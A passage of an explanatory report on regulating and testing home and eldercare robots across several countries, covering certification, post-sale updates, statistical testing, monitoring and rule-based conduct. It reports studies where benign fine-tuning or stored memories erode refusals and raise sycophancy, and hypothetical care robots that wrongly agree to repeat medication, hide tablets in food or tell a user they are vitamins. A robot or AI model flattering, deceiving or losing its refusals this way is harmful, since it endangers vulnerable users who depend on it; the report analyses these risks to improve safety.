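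Japanese approval also does not easily carry over to other countries. In papers for the same meeting, the economy ministry warns manufacturers that other countries treat transfer and toileting aids as medical devices that need approval. Even for ordinary robots, requirements differ between markets. *各国規格・規制に準拠した試験・認証サービス*, a guide for exporters from the testing company TÜV Rheinland, lists ISO 13482 for the United States and Canada, its Japanese version JIS B 8445 for Japan, and separate household electrical safety standards for all three.

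### The United States: voluntary standards and recalls

The Consumer Product Safety Commission acts mainly after home robots go on sale, because it does not approve them beforehand. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. The commission may write a mandatory standard only if a voluntary one would not reduce the risk enough or too few companies would follow it. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to support good voluntary standards, which can keep the commission from imposing its own.

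UL 3300 is the main voluntary standard for service and companion robots. UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025) covers only the safety of a product's robotic function and supplements the standards for its other functions. A robot that heats food would also have to meet the requirements for heating appliances. When UL issued the first version, it listed the subjects of the evaluation as movement in several directions, fire and electric shock, outside manipulation of the robot, types of user, and surroundings (UL, 2020). Including the type of user is promising for care, since a floor robot that is safe around shop staff may trip someone with a walking frame.

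UL 3300 does not seem to have been written mainly for care in private homes. UL Standards & Engagement's *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) describes robots used by or near the general public, with restaurants, grocery stores and banks as examples. UL Solutions offers certification to both UL 3300 and ISO 13482 (*Consumer and commercial robots*), and a manufacturer selling to frail people would have good reason to want both.

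A care home may have less freedom than a family to use an uncertified robot. A care home is a workplace, and federal workplace rules generally require a recognised testing laboratory to approve electrical equipment. The same robot in the 84-year-old woman's flat needs no such approval unless staff work with it there. Large shops and insurers may also choose to require a certificate for commercial reasons.

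None of this covers what a robot says, which US states have begun to regulate through laws on companion chatbots. Some of these laws also apply to physical products. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It exempts voice-controlled speakers that do neither, such as a smart speaker that sets timers, but may cover a talking robot that remembers last week's conversation. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

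The reminders would reach a child, but not the 84-year-old. New York's law suits her better because it covers users of any age. Companies must tell them at the start, and then every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human, though three hours is a long time for someone with dementia.

US federal action on children's robots has focused more on data than on the robots' behaviour. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission accused the robot toy maker Apitor of letting a Chinese company collect children's locations without parental consent through the app that controls its toys. A California bill introduced in January 2026, SB 867, proposed a much blunter measure, a four-year ban on toys with companion chatbots. A ban avoids having to define a safe conversation with a five-year-old, but it would also remove good toys.

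### China: trials in homes and a standard that excludes safety

China is testing eldercare robots in real-world use on a larger scale. Under a national pilot that began in 2025, a company testing a home robot must run at least 200 units in at least 200 homes for at least six months. This should reveal practical failures that would not show up in a laboratory, such as a robot being unable to get past slippers left by a bed.

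Such a trial gives much less evidence about rare accidents. 200 robots running day and night for six months would accumulate about 876,000 hours. If no dangerous failure occurred in that time, a tester could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about one in 290,000 hours. That falls just short of performance level c in the standard for machine controls. The example robot's bumper needs level e, which is more than thirty times stricter than the rate the trial could show. If the robots were active for only four hours a day, the trial could show only that the rate was below about one in 49,000 hours.

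China also led work on IEC 63310, an international standard for robots that help people live independently at home. IEC's *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025) covers how well a robot performs services such as monitoring, communication and help with moving around. It explicitly excludes safety and robots for medical purposes. *机器人养老，离我们不远了？* (唐慧婕, 2026) calls it the international standard for eldercare robots, which makes it sound like a safety standard.

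*Funktionale Leistungskriterien für AAL-Roboter im vernetzten Wohnumfeld*, DIN's German edition of a performance standard for assisted living robots, states that the standard is intended as a basis for certification as well as design and testing. A manufacturer could therefore advertise a genuine certificate for an "assisted living robot" that had never undergone a collision test. Performance standards are still useful, because a monitoring robot that misses falls is dangerous even if it never bumps into anyone. But the name could mislead buyers, and sellers could reduce that risk by printing "performance only" next to the certification mark.

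China has a recommended national version of ISO 13482 and a voluntary robot certificate, the CR mark. Its compulsory certification covers electric toys but has no category for eldercare robots. In February 2026, a committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoid robot standards that includes safety and ethics. Planned mandatory standards would give part of this framework legal force.

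UBTech has already taken more than 13,361 advance orders for the U1, a lifelike humanoid sold for emotional companionship, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). Deliveries are due to start in September. UBTech says its model recognises over 20 emotions with more than 90% accuracy. In July, two industry bodies published an initiative on such robots that urges companies to practise "technology for good". UBTech, which says its robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners", has started putting the principles into practice. But the initiative has no tests or penalties, so it depends on the goodwill of companies that profit when users become attached to their robots.

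In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services. They cover products and services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with people, including by voice, a definition broad enough to include a companion robot. Companies would have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use and help older users name an emergency contact. They would not be allowed to offer older people imitations of their relatives.

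That last rule would stop a company from giving the example robot the voice and manner of the woman's late husband, but it would not clearly stop the robot from assuring her in its own voice that he will be home for supper. The draft's caution is justified because a woman with early dementia may be unable to tell the imitation from her husband, though some families would want it and find it comforting.

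### South Korea: certificates for pavements and toys

South Korea certifies some robots strictly, but its requirements don't depend on how frail the people around them are. Since November 2023, mobile robots have been allowed to use pavements if they pass an operational safety certification. Robots that move around only inside a home don't need this certificate. The compulsory KC safety scheme applies to listed products, including toys, chargers and lithium batteries. People could easily mistake a KC mark on a home robot's charger for approval of the robot.

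South Korea's long-term care insurance pays for welfare equipment on a separate approved list, up to 1.6 million won per person a year. A pilot that began in 2023 provisionally admits some newer devices, starting with incontinence sensors and mouth-cleaning devices. As in Japan, the state can use this funding to demand better evidence from manufacturers without making certification compulsory for everyone.

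Korean companies can also test their robots for foreign markets at home. I-Connect007 reports that UL Solutions has set up a robot laboratory in South Korea that focuses on UL 3300. A Korean companion robot may therefore have this American certification, although neither South Korea nor the United States requires it.

The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, adds duties for "high-impact" AI in listed fields such as healthcare, medical devices and the assessment of pupils. The list does not include housework or companionship, so the duties would probably not apply to the model that plans the example robot's errands, even though it could cause the robot to bring the woman a second dose of her tablets. If a robot uses generative AI, the company must tell users in advance, whether or not the AI is high-impact. Companies that supply high-impact AI must try to obtain certification beforehand,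 but they are not required to have it.

### Do certified robots hurt fewer people?

The case for certification rests largely on compliance, which is indirect evidence of safety. CYBERDYNE presents its certificates as proof that its products satisfy the standard, and the RT.1 announcement also relies on compliance and gives no injury figures. A robot that stays upright on a test slope is less likely to topple onto its user, but the test cannot measure how many injuries that prevents in homes, or whether users take more risks because they trust the certification mark.

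A direct comparison of injury rates for certified and uncertified robots would need a great many robots. Suppose uncertified robots seriously injured one person per 1,000 robots a year and certification halved that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow about 47,000 robots of each kind for a year. They would also have to account for other differences between the groups, because careful companies are more likely to seek certificates and care homes may give certified robots to their frailest residents.

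Japan already collects some of the information needed to compare injury rates for certified and uncertified machines. According to 厚生労働省's *平成29年度福祉用具臨床的評価事業 事業報告書* (2018), manufacturers have had to report serious accidents involving welfare equipment since May 2007. These reports alone cannot give an injury rate, because they do not show how many machines were in use or for how long. But providers that receive the technology subsidy must already report to the government for three years. If the ministry added hours of use, injuries and certification status to those reports, it could begin to make the comparison.

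## Learning and software updates after sale

A certificate or declaration of conformity describes a robot at the time of its assessment. The example robot gets new software every month, and its behaviour can also change in four other ways.

### Five kinds of change

| Change | Who knows about it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer sends an update | The manufacturer, and the family if it reads the release notes | The manufacturer |
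| The robot learns from one household | Possibly nobody | The family, if it can erase what the robot has stored |
| The model developer replaces its model | The developer, and the manufacturer if the developer tells it | The developer, or the manufacturer while the old version is still available |
| A user or another company adds a skill | Whoever installed it | Usually the same person, by removing it |
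| The person or the home changes | Relatives and carers, if they notice | Nobody |

Updates from the manufacturer are the easiest to trace, because the manufacturer can keep every version and reissue an old one. The family has much less control. A daughter may read "improved conversation" in the release notes and have no way to find out what the robot will now say differently to her mother.

Few robots so far retrain themselves in people's homes. According to the survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), developers typically train a humanoid's controller in simulation or from demonstrations and then freeze it. A robot can instead adapt to its user through stored notes. The robot system in *CarryOn* (2026), for example, stores its user's preferences but keeps the same trained action model. The example robot might store that the woman has tea at four and hates being corrected. These notes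 become part of the model's input, so the robot may answer her differently from how it answered the testers, even though its model is the same.

A developer can give a robot a new model without any visible sign. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) presents a home robot whose trained policies sit behind a stable interface, so engineers can swap in better ones without changing the rest of the system. This is good engineering, but it also means the manufacturer could miss a change in behaviour unless it tests for one.

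New skills can interfere with old ones. *When Robots Sleep* (2026) describes how a robot that learns skills one after another in a single shared policy can become unreliable overall, even though each skill still works some of the time on its own. The user can delete a skill that is a separate program, but if training has merged it into the shared policy, someone has to restore an earlier copy of the policy.

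The last kind of change is in the user and leaves no trace in the software. A robot's safeguards can weaken as the user declines, even if the robot stays the same. Suppose the woman walked unaided in March and understood the robot when it asked, "Is this the right box?" By November she uses a walking frame and says yes to everything, so her answer is no longer a reliable check.

### Harmless training, less safe behaviour

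Recent experiments suggest that ordinary improvements can make a robot more dangerous. In *HazardArena* (2026), researchers trained a robot arm's model further, using only safe tasks. The arm then completed 46.0% of the safe tasks, but also 39.6% of matching unsafe ones. In one set of tasks involving a baby, the safe and unsafe instructions required the same hand-over movement, which the model had learned without learning when to refuse. When the researchers added examples of refusal to the training, unsafe completions fell to 0.4% and the arm performed the safe tasks just as well. Adding such examples takes little effort, at least for hazards that the trainers have anticipated.

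*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) found that, across 91 hazardous household scenes, some robot models rarely caused harm but also rarely finished the task. Further training on demonstrations without hazards made them better at completing tasks safely, but also more likely to carry out hazardous actions. A manufacturer that reports a low rate of harm should therefore also report how often the robot completes its tasks.

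Language models have a similar weakness. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which only 100 harmless training examples severely damaged a model's safety. Filters that remove toxic text cannot prevent this, because the examples contain nothing toxic. For models that process speech, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless training raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to as much as 87% in the worst case, which used specially selected data. The models could still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them, so a tester who only asks a model whether something is dangerous would miss the problem.

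Stored memories can weaken safety without any retraining. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested conversational agents that stored harmless facts about their users. In most categories, they complied with harmful requests more often than agents with no memory. Safety fell most in agents that stored detailed episodes and least in one that stored more abstract notes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusals of harmful instructions fell by 45% after it had built up memories of past work. The figure is unlikely to be the same for a care robot, which gets very different requests.

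For the woman in the flat, the more likely danger is that the robot agrees with her when it should not. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured this tendency, called sycophancy, in 14 models. Placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of about seven percentage points. A long conversation between the profile and the question reduced the effect but did not remove it. The earlier *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found exceptions, including Llama 4 Scout, whose sycophancy did not rise with a memory profile, perhaps because it was bad at building one. An increase of seven points could matter in home care because a woman who forgets that she has taken her morning tablets may ask for them again every day, and the robot could wrongly agree each time.

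A robot's users also change after it is sold. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Several of the changes over that time came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation, so switching off a robot's memory would not stop its user from coming to treat it differently. A care robot may also spend years with one person, far longer than the study's five days.

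### When a change creates a new manufacturer

EU machinery law deals with later changes mainly through the concept of substantial modification. Under Article 3(16) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a change is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on sale or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
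3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety controls, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. They must assess its risks, follow the right conformity procedure and declare on their sole responsibility that it complies. For example, if a care home installs another company's software that makes a robot's arm faster, and the faster arm needs an extra sensor connected to the safety controls, the care home probably becomes the manufacturer, although a court might decide that the software company carried out the modification. The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they modify a machine in any way that might affect its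 compliance.

Private users who modify their own robots for their own use are exempt. This is fair to the daughter, who could hardly write a technical file, but it means that nobody has to reassess the robot if she installs the same software.

The fourth condition excludes most of the changes that matter in care. If a new model makes the example robot more willing to bring a second dose of heart tablets, the fix is a better rule about medicines, not a guard or a wider base. The change is therefore not substantial, however dangerous it is. A change in what the robot says to the woman would rarely count as substantial either, and a change in the woman herself is not a modification of the machine.

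The second condition excludes many of the manufacturer's own updates. It is unclear how precisely a manufacturer must plan an update for it to be excluded. A sentence in the manual such as "we will improve the software from time to time" should not be enough, because it describes nothing specific enough to assess. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021) supports a strict reading. It reports that some national authorities wanted a new conformity assessment and CE marking for any update that affected safety and was missing from the original risk assessment. The fourth condition makes the final regulation weaker than what those authorities wanted.

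Other duties still apply to updates. The manufacturer must keep its declaration of conformity up to date. If it has reason to believe that a robot no longer complies, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the robot. If a notified body has approved the design of the person detector, the manufacturer must tell that body about changes that may affect compliance and get further approval. The robot must be able to show which safety software it is running. The daughter could look up the version of the person detector, but the manufacturer need not show her the version of a conversation model that has no safety function.

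### Limits on learning and plans approved in advance

Section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III requires manufacturers to plan for change by setting the limits of the safety functions in the original risk assessment. It also bans hazardous changes to settings by the robot or its operators.

The manufacturer divides the robot's settings into those it can change through learning and those it cannot. The example robot is allowed to learn where the cups are and when the woman likes her tea, but not to change the arm's speed limit or relax the rule about medicines, however often she complains. An engineer can protect such rules by keeping them in a separate program that the learning process cannot alter. This method does not work nearly as well for conversation, because no single setting controls whether a robot flatters someone.

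The AI Act lets providers have later changes approved in advance. Article 43(4) (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*) requires a new conformity assessment whenever someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. For systems that keep learning after sale, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes, and gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may require a new assessment.

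*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that lists many future changes has more work at the start and less later. The paper leaves open whether replacing the underlying general-purpose model counts as a substantial modification, since that depends on what the provider anticipated. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this when the paper appeared in June.

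An approved change to one system can cause problems in another that depends on it. In CERRE's example, a planned update makes a hospital's risk-scoring system more accurate for older patients. Another company's alarm system uses those scores to determine when to warn nurses, and it may now work worse without having changed itself. Similarly, if the wording of requests from the example robot's conversation model changes, the control policy may misinterpret them, even though both models passed their own tests.

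Article 43(4) will apply to high-risk AI in toys and medical devices from August 2028, but probably not to the example robot. The Commission must carry some AI Act provisions over into machinery law, and the list in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* includes technical documentation but not Article 43. A robot manufacturer may therefore have to describe its planned changes without gaining the legal benefit of having them approved. If the conversation model isn't high-risk, nobody had to assess it, so there is no approved version to compare a new one with.

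The United States has a more developed system for medical devices. Since December 2022, American law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a version of the example robot as a medical device that detects falls. Its plan might allow retraining on new recordings to reduce false alarms. The protocol could require each new version to detect at least 95% of the falls in a test set that the developers never see, with separate results for people over 80. If a version passes, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. Adding advice on medicines is outside the plan and will probably require a new submission.

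Having the FDA approve the method for updates rather than each update is a sensible compromise, because reviewing every monthly update would create a bottleneck and companies would put off improvements that protect people. The main weakness is that the manufacturer judges the result. Developers also learn a little about the test set each time a version fails, so a set that is reused every month gradually becomes a less reliable test. The plan should specify when the manufacturer must replace the set.

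### Three hundred thousand trials per update

*Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) describes a training method that kept a robot's average loss of earlier skills below 5% in two benchmarks. The paper still recommends independent tests after each update and a way to return to the previous version, because the method may miss rare situations that matter for safety. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise recommends that developers release a new policy only after it passes tests on new and old tasks. Neither recommendation specifies how many tests are enough.

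The 3/*n* rule for hours of running without a failure also works for single interactions. If the true chance of a harmful act is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The tester needs about 300,000 trials with no harmful acts to show that the robot commits fewer than one per 100,000 interactions. The real-robot tests in *HazardArena* used 100 trials per condition, which is reasonable for research, but even 100 trials with no harmful acts would show only that the rate was below about 3%.

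A target of one harmful act per 100,000 interactions is not too strict. If 10,000 robots each had 50 interactions a day, there would still be five harmful acts a day across all the homes.

The tests are slow on a real robot. If each trial takes three minutes, including resetting the scene, 300,000 trials take 15,000 hours. Thirty robots working day and night would need three weeks, and updates are due every month.

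A good robot can also fail the test. If its true rate is one harmful act in 300,000 trials, a third of the target rate, it has only a 37% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a harmful act. After one harmful act, the tester needs about 474,000 trials in total to support the same claim, and after two, about 630,000. Checking whether an update has made the robot worse takes even more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one harmful act in 100,000 trials to two, the tester would need about 2.4 million trials of each version.

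Testers can save work by running the old and new versions of the software on the same recorded situations and examining only the cases where they act differently. If the versions differ in 1% of 300,000 recordings, the tester has 3,000 cases to judge. This works well for single decisions, such as whether a shape on the floor is a person, but badly for conversations, because once the new version gives a different answer, the recording no longer shows how the user would have replied.

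Simulation saves far more time. A developer with enough computers can run 300,000 simulated conversations in a day or so, and can include dangers that nobody should stage with a real person, such as a child climbing onto the base. But the results apply only to the simulated world. Suppose one real situation in 50,000 is a kind the simulator never produces, and the robot does harm in half of those. Its true rate of harm is at least one in 100,000 situations, even if it passes every simulated trial. Simulated people are a particular weakness, since few developers have good data on how someone with dementia responds to a robot.

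In a staged release, the manufacturer sends an update to a small group first and collects evidence from real homes before sending it to everyone else. With 10,000 robots, a first group of 1% has about 35,000 interactions in a week. If the update has made harmful acts ten times more common than the target, the group will probably experience three or four of them, with a 97% chance of at least one. The delay protects the other 99% of households from a serious mistake. However, the group would need 60 days to collect 300,000 interactions, and two more updates would have arrived by then.

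These figures also hold only if someone notices and reports each harmful act. If the manufacturer hears of only one in ten, its chance of learning about the problem in that week falls from 97% to 30%. People with dementia are among the least likely to report anything, so the manufacturer has a good reason to leave them out of the first group. But it would then learn little from the trial about how the update affects them. A fair arrangement would include some people with dementia, with their families' agreement and a carer who checks on each of them every day.

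Manufacturers can avoid much of the retesting by changing less of the software in each update. If the rule for giving medicine and the arm's speed limit are in separate programs that an update doesn't change, the old evidence for them still holds. Monthly updates are a commercial choice, and two well-tested updates a year may serve a frail person better.

### Monitoring the robot after approval

Some engineers want to replace the single approval with continuous monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. In a dynamic safety case, engineers connect each claim to data from robots in use. The manufacturer of the example robot might claim that its camera almost always detects a person before the bumper touches them. The robots would count every time the bumper touched a person the camera had not detected. If the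 count passed a set limit, the claim would no longer hold, and the robots would have to move more slowly until engineers found the cause.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a draft paper from the company Wybe Labs, turn this idea into a general scheme. They treat the certified robot as a region *B*, containing all the states that the certification covers, and write *S*(*t*) for the robot's state at time *t*. Compliance then depends on the distance between them:

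Δ(*t*) = *d*(*S*(*t*), *B*)

Eide and Holt measure four kinds of drift from a robot's certified region: in the model, in the robot's tested abilities, in its performance at work and in its surroundings. The distance is zero while the robot stays inside that region. If any of the first three kinds exceeds an agreed tolerance, the required response is to restrict, retest or suspend the robot. If the surroundings have drifted past the tolerance, the certificate may no longer cover them, and the required response is to recertify the robot for the new conditions or revise the conditions of use.

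That distinction is the most useful part of the paper for care because it covers cases where the robot stays the same while the woman's abilities decline. Under such a scheme, her new walking frame and worsening memory would prompt someone to check whether the robot still suited her, which EU machinery law does not require.

Eide and Holt also base the robot's permissions on its worst confirmed behaviour rather than its average. A single bad reading doesn't count until a second reading or a sensor check confirms it, because otherwise the robot would gradually lose all its permissions to sensor faults. They also require every confirmed failure to become a test in the next certification. A manufacturer could adopt this rule immediately at little cost.

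The formula is less exact than it looks. As Eide and Holt acknowledge, nobody can measure the distance directly, so engineers must rely on indirect signs. Some, such as software versions and bumper contacts, are easy to collect. Others would require the manufacturer to record a woman's conversations and movements all day. Restrictions can also do harm. If the robot stops fetching things, she may climb onto a chair to reach them.

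*Position* (2026), a paper on machines that learn by trial and error, goes further and rejects the idea that a robot is safer if its behaviour is fixed. It argues that the world keeps changing, so such a robot either becomes unsafe or needs people to step in, which has its own risks. The world does change, as the woman's decline shows, but the robot doesn't have to learn on its own in her flat. The manufacturer can collect experience from many homes, train a new version elsewhere and test it before release, although this is slower.

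### Security updates

Manufacturers have to keep updating robots after sale because connected products need security repairs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with a data connection, including home robots, but excludes medical devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any security weakness that attackers are exploiting and any severe security incident. They must give a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. These duties also apply to robots that were already on sale.

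The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to handle security weaknesses for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Where technically feasible, they must send security updates separately from new functions. This security rule also helps with testing, because an update that fixes a weakness in the Wi-Fi software without changing the trained models does not require another 300,000 trials.

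Cybersecurity rules under EU radio equipment law have applied since 1 August 2025. They have specific categories for products intended exclusively for childcare, such as baby monitors, and for toys and wearable devices. A product in these categories that uses radio and can process personal data must protect that data even if it never connects to the internet. Eldercare has no such category, so a monitor for an older person's bedroom comes under this privacy rule only if it connects to the internet or the person wears it.

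These laws cover security weaknesses that attackers could exploit, so they do not require a manufacturer to report that a robot has become more flattering after an update.

### Accidents and recalls

The duty to report an accident depends on who bought the robot. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, the manufacturer of a consumer product, including a robot sold to families, must report any accident it learns of that caused death or serious harm to health. For a robot built for care homes, machinery law requires a report only if the manufacturer believes that the robot violates the rules and presents a risk. If a compliant robot breaks a resident's hip, the accident may therefore never appear in an official record, unless the robot is a medical device or national workplace rules apply.

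The high-risk AI requirements due to be added to machinery law by August 2028 should close part of this gap. The European Union's July 2026 law also requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template could usefully include a question about how manufacturers will learn of harm to people who cannot report it themselves.

If a manufacturer recalls a consumer product in the EU, it must contact the buyers it can identify and normally offer them at least two options from repair, replacement and refund. The recall notice must not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". For a software fault, the manufacturer can often repair every robot overnight by restoring the previous version. This is much faster than collecting thousands of robots, and it doesn't leave the people they care for without help.

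But restoring the old software may not restore the robot's earlier behaviour. If the faulty version spent a month writing notes about the woman, the old version will read those notes. The manufacturer should keep dated copies of the robot's memory as well as its software, and the family should be able to choose which copies to restore.

### When the company closes

A manufacturer can carry out these duties only while it is in business. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round failed. It made Moxie, a talking robot for children that cost $799. Moxie could not converse without the company's servers, so parents learned that it would soon stop talking. Embodied did not expect to be able to pay refunds, and it offered parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children.

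The company later released OpenMoxie, free software that lets owners run a replacement server at home, which kept some of the robots usable. But a parent needs some technical skill to set it up, and must choose and pay for a language model to supply the conversation. The parent therefore makes at least two of the five kinds of change at once, and no manufacturer tests the result.

EU law would help only a little in such a case. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that is about to close and can no longer meet its duties to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. It will not require the company to keep the servers running or release its software. Under machinery law, the example robot must keep holding the hot tea when the servers go offline, but it may stop reminding the woman to take her tablets.

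A care home can protect itself by asking for a contract that includes basic functions that work without the internet, several months' notice of any closure, and a copy of the software held by a third party who will release it if the company fails. A family buying a single robot doesn't have the bargaining power to get these terms, so lawmakers would have to set them for families.

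## Specifying and testing how a robot treats people

Physical safety tests reveal almost nothing about how a robot treats the person in its care. ISO 13482 deals with mental stress in a single clause. A robot can meet that standard, brake in time and carry tea without spilling it, and still tell a confused woman that her heart tablets are sweets. The tests also don't show whether the robot would bring a four-year-old a bread knife if the child told it to, side with a daughter against her mother, coax a lonely person into talking for another hour, or report what it sees in the bathroom.

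A robot's character is its settled way of treating people, meaning what it will do, refuse, say and conceal across situations. A single refusal to fetch a knife for a boy is little evidence of character. The refusal is settled only if the robot also refuses when the boy says please, claims that Grandma allowed it, or asks for "the shiny thing in the drawer".

### Two cases in which no part fails

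Suppose a woman refuses her heart tablets, saying she is sick of pills. Her daughter has told the robot to make sure she takes them. The robot could accept the refusal and tell nobody, ask again every ten minutes until she gives in, stir the tablets into her yoghurt, tell her they are vitamins, or message her daughter.

The camera, the arm and the speech software work perfectly in every version, so an engineer would find no faulty part. The versions differ in how much weight the robot gives to her refusal, her health and her daughter's instructions. Guidance for English care homes allows staff to hide medicine in food only after establishing that the resident cannot make the decision herself and that hiding it is in her best interests. A robot that hides it because her daughter said "make sure" skips both steps.

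Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, describe the reverse case, in which a care-home resident asks a robot for her insulin. They want the robot to recognise that it has no authority to give medicine, decline politely, alert a nurse and record the exchange, all without upsetting her. The alert is needed because a robot that only declined would leave her without insulin.

Suppose the grandson says, "I'll tell you a secret, but you can't tell anyone." The secret may be that he made a birthday card, that he has two of his grandmother's tablets in his pocket, or that someone is hurting him. The robot has to answer before he reveals which. If it promises, it may later have to break the promise or hide a danger. Reporting everything to his mother would spoil the surprise of the card, and could put him at greater risk if she is the one hurting him.

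English guidance tells school staff never to promise a child that they will keep a report of abuse to themselves. A robot could do the same and say, "I can't promise that, but you can tell me." Children do see robots as possible confidants. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (Kahn et al., 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person, and most said afterwards that they could trust it with secrets.

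### Conduct as rules with exceptions

In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues published a method for turning principles such as respect for the user's autonomy into rules a robot can follow. They call these SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users choose a principle. They then look for something observable that can stand for it, such as whether the user agrees, and match that to something the robot can do, such as recognising a spoken yes or no.

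*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes rules that govern how a system responds to particular situations rather than its overall goals. Each rule has a trigger, a default response, often a time limit, and exceptions that begin with "unless".

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a wheeled home robot with one arm, which helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define both jobs. The table states three of the rules in plain words.

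| Trigger | Default response | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is busy, remind them later |
| The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not agree, do not call for 4 minutes |

The three rules conflict, although they look reasonable and a committee could easily approve them. Software can find the conflict by translating the rules into logic and searching for situations in which no robot could obey them all. Suppose the user falls at noon and says she doesn't want help, so the robot must not call before 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the robot must call by 12:03, so it has to break one of the rules.

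Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling after a user refuses help to one minute. This works if the fall comes before the smoke alarm, but the rules can still conflict if the alarm comes first. If the alarm sounds at noon, the robot must call by 12:02. But if it waits, and the user falls and refuses help at 12:01:30, it may not call until 12:02:30. An explicit exception for fire would be safer, and the paper's description of the finished robot gives the smoke alarm priority.

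A second program checks the whole set of rules against the robot's purpose. It shows that the rules would always stop the robot from calling for help for an unconscious person, who cannot agree to the call. The repaired rule bans the call only if the person responds and does not agree. The robot therefore needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person answers.

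Even the repaired rule neither bans nor requires a call once the minute is over, so a woman with a broken hip who says "Don't fuss, I'm fine" could lie there all afternoon without the robot breaking any rule. Someone has to notice this gap and require the robot to ask again. The checking program can find such a gap only if someone has listed that outcome as one to avoid.

The engineers can then enforce the rules with a separate program that blocks or requires actions while the robot is running. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows that ordinary logic software, already available for robots, can do the necessary reasoning. Another tool checks the robot's design against the rules. In one example, the designers had let the robot finish fetching ingredients before it dealt with an emergency. The tool found a sequence of events in which the call for help came five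 minutes after the fall, one minute later than the rule allows.

For the example robot, the family and a doctor might begin with these rules about tablets:

- When she refuses a tablet, offer it again within an hour, unless she has told the robot to stop asking.
- When she has not taken her heart tablet by noon, tell her daughter within ten minutes.
- When she asks the robot to keep something from her daughter, do not tell her daughter.

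A checker would quickly show that the last two rules conflict if the woman refuses the tablet and adds, "Don't tell my daughter," but it cannot settle whose wish should prevail. One fair answer is for the woman to agree, while she still can, which missed tablets her daughter should hear about. That agreement becomes an exception to the third rule, and a fourth rule requires the robot to tell the woman before it messages her daughter. The method's main benefit is that people have this argument in advance, with the woman taking part.

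Its main weakness is that exact rules depend on the robot's inexact perception. A rule may apply when "she refuses a tablet", but she might refuse by turning her head, closing her lips or saying "later, dear". If a trained model misses one refusal in ten, the rules will fail in those cases even if they are perfectly consistent. The child's secret is even harder to recognise, because nobody can list everything a four-year-old might say when someone is hurting him.

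Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge such problems, and they consider cancelling a robot a legitimate outcome if people cannot agree on its rules or the robot cannot sense what the rules depend on. That is admirable, but few companies would cancel a product after spending millions on it.

### Conduct as a description to learn from

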